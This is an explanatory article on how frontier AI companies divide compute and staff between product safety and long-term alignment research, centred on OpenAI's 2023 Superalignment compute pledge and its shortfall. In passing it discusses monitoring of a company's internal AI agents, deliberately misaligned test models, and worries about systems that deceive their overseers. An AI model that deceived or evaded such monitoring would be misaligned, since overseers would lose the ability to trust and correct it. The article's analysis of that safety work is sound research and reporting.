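# How frontier AI companies divide resources between product safety and long-term alignment research

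## Product safety, long-term alignment research and the ways to measure spending on each

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them pay people to work on AI safety, but that term covers jobs that can have little in common. Product safety is the work of keeping a released system from harming or offending its current users and third parties. Long-term alignment research tries to make future systems, which may be more capable than the people overseeing them, pursue what their developers intend. The two compete for researchers, managers' attention and compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips).

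The split between product safety and long-term alignment research is hard to measure from outside a company because some work belongs to both categories, and every public number depends on a choice about what to count.

### What falls on each side

Product safety includes finding and closing accounts that use a chatbot to write scam letters, training a model to refuse certain requests, and keeping sexual material away from users under eighteen. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, it had trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests and used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content (OpenAI, 2022). The company expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and to flag some acceptable content by mistake. Product safety failures tend to surface quickly because users can post screenshots of them.

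Long-term alignment research addresses a different worry. People can check a chatbot's recipe, but they may not be able to check the work of a system that knows far more than they do, and training methods that rely on human checking would then stop working. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, 2023) announced a team with four years to solve this problem and set out several lines of work, none of which a customer using the chatbot to draft emails would notice. Scalable oversight means getting AI systems to help people judge other AI systems on tasks too hard for people alone. For example, a second model might read a long computer program and point the human reviewer to suspicious lines. Interpretability means studying a model's internal computations in the hope of finding problems that its answers hide. OpenAI also planned to train misaligned models on purpose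 to test whether its own checks would catch them.

OpenAI made the same distinction. Leike and Sutskever said the new team's work would add to the company's existing efforts on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance.

Three activities are hard to classify as either product safety or long-term alignment research. One is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company runs these tests on a model it is about to sell, which looks like product safety, but results from several generations of models also help it forecast what later systems will be able to do. Anthropic assigns both the testing and the forecasting to its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests its models.

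Security salaries also pay for both immediate and long-term protection. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft keeps a trade secret safe today, and in a few years might prevent hostile groups from getting a much more dangerous model.

Monitoring, the automated checking of what models do, is hard to classify when a company applies it to its own AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that every action was checked before the agent carried it out. The checks blocked about one action in 47,000. No customer is involved, and the checks look for systems doing something their developer didn't intend, which is the present form of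 the alignment problem. But a company with 30,000 agents acting inside its own systems would probably want the checks even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

### RLHF, which fits under either heading

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its output, is the hardest case to classify. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of the current era in alignment and says all the leading labs use it.

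Learning from human ratings is older than modern chatbots. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces it to work by Knox and Stone in 2008. OpenAI built on a version from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward. Video games already have a score, but it is unclear how to write one for scrambling an egg, and a robot can maximise a badly written score without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano and colleagues linked this difficulty to the wider concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

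Their way round it was to have the machine learn the reward from people. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A second model, the reward model, then learned to predict the choices. If r(A) is the total reward that it assigns to clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

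$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. If A's total is two points higher, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, while the other system learns to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

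Five years later OpenAI's Alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that the company already sold through its API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 prompts.
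2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From such rankings, on 33,000 prompts, a reward model learned to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts with no person in the loop. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

Developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh rankings of the improved model. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. InstructGPT's main training run took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.

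OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Leike called this the first time the company had applied its several years of alignment research to its product. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, having trained it by the same methods with small changes to the data. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), some estimates put ChatGPT at 100 million users two months after launch, and Microsoft was already adding the technology to Office through its $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

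RLHF made OpenAI's model good enough to sell, but the evidence that it made ChatGPT a hit by itself is weak. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* compares ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta had released two weeks earlier and withdrew after complaints that it made things up. Both ran on the same basic technology, and the Times names human feedback as the difference, but the two products may have differed in other ways too. OpenAI had also been selling access to a model trained with RLHF for ten months before ChatGPT, and it attracted far less attention. ChatGPT, released in November, added a free web page where anyone could hold a conversation.

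Spending on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could be counted as either long-term alignment research or product safety. An alignment team developed the technique for alignment reasons, and Ouyang and colleagues argued that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use it as a building block. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its customers' prompts to make present outputs better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that working on today's models meant not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They also noted in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, and that their own work differed in its purpose, which was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models and not just to serve one company's use. Records of computing costs, such as electricity bills, don't show that purpose.

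Spending on RLHF could arguably be counted as neither product safety nor long-term alignment research. When the prompt asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. In 2022 the technique mostly made the model follow instructions. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) treats RLHF as a safety procedure only if the human preferences let training remove every unsafe capability that the model inherited from its earlier training. By July 2023 Leike and Sutskever were listing RLHF among the current techniques that would not scale to superintelligence, since it depends on people's ability to supervise AI.

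The team doing the work may also have changed. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on a discussion site for alignment researchers, thinks that the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist at OpenAI, built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, RLHF moved from the alignment team's budget to another team's within a year.

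### Four public measures

Outsiders can estimate spending on product safety and long-term alignment research in four ways. Headcount is the most intuitive, but it counts a researcher with ten chips the same as one with ten thousand. It also leaves out people who aren't employees, such as the contractors OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI to help train InstructGPT. The company decides whether an engineer who spends one day a week on abuse filters counts as safety staff. Outside estimates often have to rely on former employees, who may have left over how the company divided its resources.

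Organisation charts are easy to get because companies announce their teams, but they show only that a team exists and who leads it, not what resources it has. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the compute that the company had promised it. A new team may also consist largely of existing staff. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported Leike's statement that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one, so counting the new team as entirely new effort would have overstated the increase. Companies have an obvious interest in announcing teams, and critics can wrongly assume that the work stopped when a team closes.

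Anyone can check a count of published papers, but the count gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project. Product safety work also produces few papers, partly because a detailed account of an abuse filter would help abusers. Companies can withhold research that looks bad or would help a competitor. The result can also depend on how the papers are classified. Anthropic's *Research* page, for example, groups the company's posts by team, with 50 for alignment, 35 for interpretability, 39 for the Frontier Red Team and 108 for four other groups. If no post appears twice, alignment and interpretability make up 37% of the total. Including the red team, whose evaluations fall between product safety and long-term alignment research, raises the share to 53%.

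Compute is the measure closest to money, at least for work that needs many chips. Some good research needs little compute, so a low share might only reflect the kind of research being done. A larger problem is that outsiders can't see the logs, and the company chooses which week to sample and how to classify jobs. When Anthropic reported that 6% of its AI-research compute went to safety in a sample week, it had counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability, which lowered the figure. A less scrupulous company could reverse the rule and report a higher number for the same compute use. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to track such figures. That would help with the logs, though the evaluators would still need a rule for classifying RLHF.

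### A share of what?

A safety share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety work, and for compute at least three totals are in use. All compute includes everything the company runs, including the chips that serve customers. R&D compute includes only research and model development. Compute secured by a date is the amount the company had arranged by a particular day, and it stays fixed as the company grows.

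OpenAI's data centre power capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to the company's own figures, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A hypothetical company growing at a similar pace has secured 100 megawatts on the day it makes a safety promise. Two years later it runs 900, of which 600 serve customers and 300 go to R&D. Of the R&D share, interpretability and oversight research use 9 megawatts, dangerous-capability evaluations and monitoring of the company's own agents use 11, and RLHF uses 25.

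| What counts as safety work | Megawatts | Share of all compute (900) | Share of R&D compute (300) | Share of compute secured at the promise (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and oversight only | 9 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Also evaluations and monitoring | 20 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Also RLHF | 45 | 5% | 15% | 45% |

The company uses its chips the same way in every cell of the table, so a spokesman could correctly say that it devotes 45% to safety, and a critic could correctly say 1%. Under the middle definition, the company could also claim to be keeping a promise to devote a fifth to safety. The table excludes the filters that screen customers' conversations because they run on the 600 megawatts outside R&D. Adding them to the numerator while still dividing by R&D compute would give a larger but meaningless percentage.

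Real companies' total compute is harder to define. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that including the Microsoft servers that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers might add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta runs its advertising and content recommendations on the same kinds of chips as its frontier models. Total compute for those two companies therefore covers other businesses as well as frontier AI development.

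Denominators can also change when other sources report a company's figures. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to that date, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14* newsletter shortened to "20% of OpenAI's compute". *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg story by Ghaffary, gave Anthropic's figure for research compute as a share of its "computing resources". Neither change looks deliberate, but both make a share of some of a company's compute look like a share of all of it.

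### The commercial claim

The history of RLHF suggests that the market pays for the parts of alignment that users can see and underfunds the rest. Ouyang and colleagues made a related point about the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when its developer aligns it. They reasoned that a technique with a high tax might never be adopted, and that RLHF's tax was low. RLHF also had buyers because anyone could compare two answers and prefer one, whereas interpretability has no equivalent demonstration for customers.

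If the claim is right, refusals, filters and RLHF should keep pace as revenue grows, while research with no visible benefit should lose ground and be the first to lose chips when they are scarce. The claim is open to doubt, because a company may also fund invisible work out of fear of its own agents, in expectation of regulation, or to keep researchers who would otherwise leave. Anthropic, for example, screens its internal agents even though customers can't see that work. A falling share of compute wouldn't settle the matter either. If the invented company had given safety 20 megawatts from the first day and never changed that amount, safety's share of its compute would still have dropped from 20% to 2.2%. To attribute such a drop to commercial pressure, one would need to know whether researchers asked for more compute and managers refused, and whether product work kept its share over the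 same two years.

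## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged a large block of compute to it. The goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", so by mid-2027. Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, made the problem his core research focus and led the team with Leike, the head of alignment. They said they chose the term "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, over AGI (artificial general intelligence) to stress the higher level of capability. They would count the problem as solved only if they could also convince other machine-learning and safety researchers that it was.

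OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. In the opening lines it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which a reader might have taken to mean a team. Further down, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent systems. OpenAI also expected many of its other teams to contribute. In an interview that summer, Leike told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, and that another group that was good at scaling methods up might end up using a lot of it. By "secured" he meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had already ordered.

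In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike explained why OpenAI chose a fifth. He said the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and he thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined. A much larger number would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could keep its word and still train state-of-the-art models.

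### The automated alignment researcher

Leike and Sutskever planned to have AI do the work of aligning a superintelligence. They wanted to build a system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, run it on a great deal of compute, and have it work out how to align its successors. Leike expected to hand the work over one kind of task at a time, such as coding an experiment or suggesting the next one. Most of the gain comes from handing over the last of the work. If people still do a tenth of it, the same staff can produce at most ten times as much, and if they do a hundredth, at most a hundred times as much. Leike hoped to get their share down to a hundredth or a thousandth.

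This plan needed chips more than people. Leike had about 20 staff in July 2023, expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year, and doubted that the team would ever pass 100. He described its main bet as turning compute into alignment. For example, OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain what each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responds to. The explanations weren't very good, but the method could use as many chips as were available. He also told Wiblin that nothing the team had was ready to run at scale yet, which would be an innocent reason to use little compute at first and most of it later.

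Filan objected that a system good enough to do alignment research would need to be creative, to plan, and to understand how AI systems deceive people, and that this combination is dangerous in itself. Anyone who managed to align such a system might have already solved the hard problems it was meant to work on. Leike answered that nobody knew in which order models would acquire these skills, and that OpenAI could give models small, self-contained tasks that require no long-term goals. Filan doubted that deciding which experiment to run next was a small task. Leike replied that people could supply the wider goals in the prompt and judge each suggestion as it came, without training the system on how a four-year project turned out. That might work, but people would still have to judge research directions, and Leike himself said that alignment experts disagree about those.

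A second worry was that an automated researcher would also speed up the development of more capable models. Leike thought alignment would gain more because it had far fewer researchers, so the same amount of automated help would make a bigger difference. This holds only if alignment gets a comparable amount of help. Automated researchers run on chips, so a company that gave nearly all its chips to capability work would have nearly all its automated researchers working on capabilities. The argument for the plan therefore relied on something like the compute pledge.

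The team also had to know whether it could trust the system. Leike wanted to keep the methods for training a model separate from those for checking it, because a model that has trained on the test will pass whether or not it is aligned. OpenAI also planned to misalign some models on purpose. It would give them a harmless aim, such as persuading someone to say a catchphrase, which Leike compared to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand.

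His timetable called for a good idea of the right techniques by mid-2025 and a mostly finished automated researcher by mid-2026, if models were capable enough by then. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it wasn't capable enough. OpenAI dissolved the team before either date.

### Research without a customer

None of this work would have led to a product, at least not soon. Leike discussed this in terms of the "alignment tax", the capability a model loses when it is made better aligned. A chatbot that is better aligned but less capable than its rivals will struggle to sell. But the automated researcher, which only OpenAI would have used, "doesn't have to compete in the market", he told Filan, so the team could accept a heavy tax as long as it trusted the result.

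By the time of the pledge, the commercially useful part of alignment had already moved to other teams. Until 2022, OpenAI's alignment team had two halves. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable current models, including GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that didn't exist yet. After ChatGPT became a large product, work on improving its RLHF spread over many teams. Leike estimated that "probably more than a hundred" people worked on it, possibly hundreds. The scalable half became the Superalignment team, which had about 20 people. By his estimate, at least five people worked on aligning current models for each one who worked on future models, at a time when OpenAI was promising the most to long-term research. His numbers are rough and come from a conversation, and much of the RLHF work was aimed at making a good product, which few people would call safety.

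Leike expected long-term alignment research and product safety to help each other to some extent. He said that if his team did its job well, its methods should help to align GPT-5, and he wanted to use that to check whether the research was useful. He also said that the success of RLHF had given companies a commercial reason to fund alignment work. But the team most wanted to produce a reliable way to measure whether a system is aligned, which could easily cost a company money. Leike described a model that would earn a billion dollars a week while a few experts remained unsure about it. Each week of delay would be expensive, and the pressure to release would grow. Better measurements would settle the disagreement, sometimes against release.

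### The weak-to-strong experiments

The team's first paper, and its main published result, came out in December 2023. It dealt with supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors. No superhuman system existed to experiment on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. For each task they did three things:

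1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained a second copy of the large model on the correct answers, as a ceiling.

A large model that simply copied its teacher would score no better than the teacher. The hope was that it would do better because it already had most of the relevant knowledge. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels may only need to show it which question it should answer. Burns and colleagues measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

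$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model trained on weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model trained on correct answers} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a large model that reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap, a PGR of 50%. A PGR of 0% means the large model does no better than the small one, and 100% means the bad labels did no harm.

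On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, the large models nearly always beat their teachers. The largest often recovered more than half of the gap, but with the smallest teacher and the largest student the median was about 25%. Burns and colleagues then added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. This raised the median to nearly 80%. GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI's summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

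It seems to have helped by stopping students from learning their teachers' mistakes. With unlimited data, ordinary training would copy the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Real training stops well short of that, but students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before seeing all the data once.

Chess was harder. The models had to find the best first move in puzzles, and with the smallest teachers their PGR was almost zero. When teacher and student were close in size, the PGR could exceed 40%, but it fell as the student grew. This suggested increasing model size in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, which helped in chess but only a little on the language tasks.

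The method worked poorly on the task closest to OpenAI's business, predicting which of several ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. The reward model does this job in RLHF. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Neither the confidence loss nor the small steps fixed this. Letting the student first train on the conversations without preference labels added about 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues reached 30–40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but they found that moment by checking against the correct answers, which nobody supervising a superhuman model would have.

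This failure matters more than the success on the language datasets. Burns and colleagues concluded that if weak supervision elicits so little of what a model knows about human preferences, ordinary RLHF will probably work badly on systems more capable than their raters. Their test was also easier than real RLHF in one respect, because they measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences and never trained another model to maximise its score, a step that tends to expose the reward model's errors.

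The experiment may overstate how well the method works in two other ways. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text, so they may copy human errors more easily than a large model copies a small model's errors. The language models' training data also probably included similar questions, whereas no one has written superhuman answers that a future model could learn from. Burns and colleagues pointed out both problems and called their methods proofs of concept that they did not recommend deploying. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has since tried several variations and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with the confidence loss. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the method that depend mainly on the quality of the weak model and the training objective.

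Research on superintelligence can also have commercial uses. Burns and colleagues listed as one advantage of their approach that aligning GPT-4 with weaker supervision would make present models more convenient to align. OpenAI pays people to compare answers, so a method that needed less expert labelling could have saved it money. But the method didn't work on the preference data, which is where it would have saved money.

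### How much compute the pledge meant

OpenAI never published a schedule for the 20%. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes someone familiar with the team's work who said there were no clear metrics for calculating it. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but nothing in the announcement settles the question.

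Two of these readings follow from two ordinary ways of counting compute. If compute is counted in chips, a company that sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years gives alignment 20% of that stock every year. If it is counted as computing work, in units such as chip-hours that a team can use up, a fifth of one year's work spread evenly over four years comes to 5% a year, a quarter as much.

The bigger issue is that the stock was fixed while the company grew. Call the compute secured by July 2023 S. Assume that OpenAI's yearly compute started at S and then tripled every year, so that it ran S, 3S, 9S and 27S. With 5% of S going to alignment each year, the share in year n is

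$$\frac{0.05\,S}{3^{\,n-1}\,S}$$

which is 5%, 1.7%, 0.6% and 0.2%. The table gives the same calculation for the other readings.

| Alignment receives | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of S each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of S each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of S for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
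| 20% of each year's own compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The growth rate is an assumption. It fits OpenAI's own figures, which show power capacity roughly tripling each year from 2023 to 2025, but those cover only part of the four years, and power is an imperfect guide because newer chips do more work per watt. If compute had only doubled each year, an even 5% of S would have been 5%, 2.5%, 1.3% and 0.6% of each year's compute. S may also have been larger than the first year's compute, since it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If S equaled the second year's compute and compute tripled each year, the shares would be 15%, 5%, 1.7% and 0.6%. In all these cases, OpenAI could have delivered the full fifth, spread evenly over four years, and still have been devoting less than 1% of its compute to the problem by the fourth year.

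Within weeks, a sceptical listener of Wiblin's raised this objection, asking whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Leike thought people should instead compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment, and said the increase was a lot more than threefold. That comparison is fair for judging whether alignment research had enough resources, but it reveals little about the company's priorities, which depend on what else it bought. When Filan asked whether the share would hold as new compute arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went, but he was optimistic that a team with a good way to use more compute would get it. According to Kahn's sources, the team got nowhere near even the original amount.

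Extra compute for alignment could also cost OpenAI revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that the company's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, about as fast as its computing capacity. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar believes the company would have grown faster with more capacity. The similar growth rates don't prove her right, because revenue also pays for chips. But managers who shared her belief would have seen every chip used for long-term research as lost sales.

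Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than it did. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it included future purchases. According to an opinion piece in The Information, the company was giving the team 20% of its compute resources, and Wiblin put the share at "over 20%" when he introduced his interview. A fifth of each year's compute would have totaled 8S over the four years, forty times the 0.2S of the 5% reading.

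By 2024 OpenAI was also describing the pledge more loosely. That summer five US senators wrote to ask whether the company would honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would do so over multiple years, NDTV reported. In a post on 1 August, Sam Altman, the chief executive, restated the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (Dataconomy, 2024), and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July. But in July 2023 OpenAI had pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence, and had described the safety of ChatGPT as separate work already under way. On Altman's wording, abuse monitoring and content filters could count towards the fifth, so OpenAI could in principle have kept its promise without doing any long-term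 alignment research.

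## The unmet pledge and the end of the superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a planned four years. Both of its leaders had just resigned, and one, Leike, had said publicly that the team was short of compute. People who worked on or near the team have since consistently told reporters that it got far less than a fifth of the compute. Whether OpenAI had already broken its promise when it closed the team depends on which compute the promised fifth referred to.

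### From the board crisis to the dissolution

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman on 17 November 2023. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Dupré recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Sutskever had prepared much of the case. According to his sworn answers from October 2025 in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he later testified he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

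Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He doesn't seem to have included his own team's access to chips among his complaints.

Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft, and five days after the firing the board, Sutskever included, voted to bring Altman back. Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023) that Sutskever had already said he deeply regretted his part and had threatened to quit unless the board resigned. He later testified that he had feared the instability would destroy the company.

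The Superalignment team lost its stronger advocate. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Kahn's sources said that after late November he had no access to the team's research and did not help direct it, despite reports that he was still co-leading it remotely. They also said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. He formally remained an employee for almost six more months, so going by its announced leadership, the team still had the company's chief scientist as one of its two heads.

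Leike's relations with Altman were strained by February 2024. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted five to seven trillion dollars for a chip venture. Many OpenAI employees learned of the plan from the newspaper. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the episode in The New Yorker, and thezvi quotes their investigation at length in *OpenAI #16*, a blog post on the company's history.

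Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May 2024, as Metz reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2024). Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike was more critical when he explained his own resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May, the same week that OpenAI demonstrated its new model GPT-4o. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote him in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

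Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and that the research was getting harder to do. He did not say in that passage how much compute the team had or lacked. His complaint also went beyond long-term research, since "safety culture and processes" would cover the checks on a model before release. By his account, product launches came ahead of both kinds of safety work, which is different from product safety taking compute from alignment.

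Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. The company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X. They thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and world-class security. Kahn took this to mean a much greater emphasis on testing models already in development than on theoretical work to make later ones safe. "Theoretical" doesn't describe the team's work very well, because its main paper reported experiments on models from the GPT-4 family. But the timing does differ, because safety work that follows each new model is mostly product safety and dangerous-capability evaluation, whereas Leike's team was preparing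 for systems that didn't exist yet. The passages Kahn quotes from the reply don't address the complaint about compute.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn explained the shortage, citing about six people who knew the team. OpenAI divided its chips through a regular budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between rounds, researchers with a new project could request "flex" compute, meaning graphics processors beyond their budget. The Superalignment team had no separate allocation for the pledge. It drew on the regular budget, where it received far less than a fifth, and senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests.

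These sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

OpenAI's quarterly budgets were poorly suited to keeping a four-year promise. In each of the about four budget rounds during the team's existence, its claim competed with the company's other needs for chips. The process Kahn describes did not reserve chips for the team to honor the July pledge.

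Kahn doesn't say how large the refused requests were or how often other teams' requests were refused, so the refusals alone can't show that OpenAI singled this team out. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This is plausible given how much compute the team's plan needed, but it is hard to check because nobody has published a list of the experiments the team couldn't run.

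The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five backed Leike's account and said that access to compute got worse after the November crisis. One said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. A shortage that began in the summer of 2023 can't have been caused by Sutskever's vote against Altman in November. Both accounts could be true if the team started with little compute and then got even less.

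### One to two per cent

The only published estimate of the team's compute came almost two years later, in Farrow and Marantz's investigation, which appeared on 6 April 2026, the same day as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told them that it actually had between one and two per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

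Old chips could make the team's real share of computing power smaller still, depending on how the four people counted. Suppose they counted processors, and the team's were all old while everyone else's were new and three times as fast. A team with 2% of the processors would then have had about 0.7% of the computing power. If the four people had already adjusted for chip quality, this correction isn't needed.

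The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the denial directly follows the sentence about better hardware, so it isn't clear whether the company also disputes the figure of one to two per cent. It offered no figure of its own there.

Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say this, OpenAI's chief technology officer had already dismissed the pledge when the company assured US senators in the summer of 2024 that it would honour it over multiple years.

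The pledge's origins also look less idealistic in this account. In the spring of 2023 Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, then dropped the idea and argued for a team inside the company. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the result was "a pretty effective retention tool". They put the possible value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars, which would be more than a tenth of the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year. That suggests why managers might have balked at the pledge and why it impressed the researchers OpenAI wanted to keep.

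The evidence supports the charge that OpenAI funded a much smaller research group than it advertised. It doesn't support thezvi's stronger claim that the superalignment effort "was always fake". The team had about 25 people when it closed and had published a substantial paper. Its leaders also kept asking for more chips, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had thought the effort was for show.

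### Named and unnamed witnesses

Leike is the only named witness to the shortage, and his on-the-record statements include no percentage. Everyone who described the size of the team's share did so anonymously. Kahn had about six sources and Farrow and Marantz had four, but some people could easily have spoken to both publications, because only a limited number of members of a 25-person team would know its compute budget and talk to a reporter. If all four of the later sources were among the earlier ones, there were about six in total.

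Other coverage adds no new findings. Quartz repeated Fortune's, and Tech Brew summarised the New Yorker's. Tech Brew also left out a qualification, saying the team's compute was "on the oldest hardware" when the researcher had said that most of it was.

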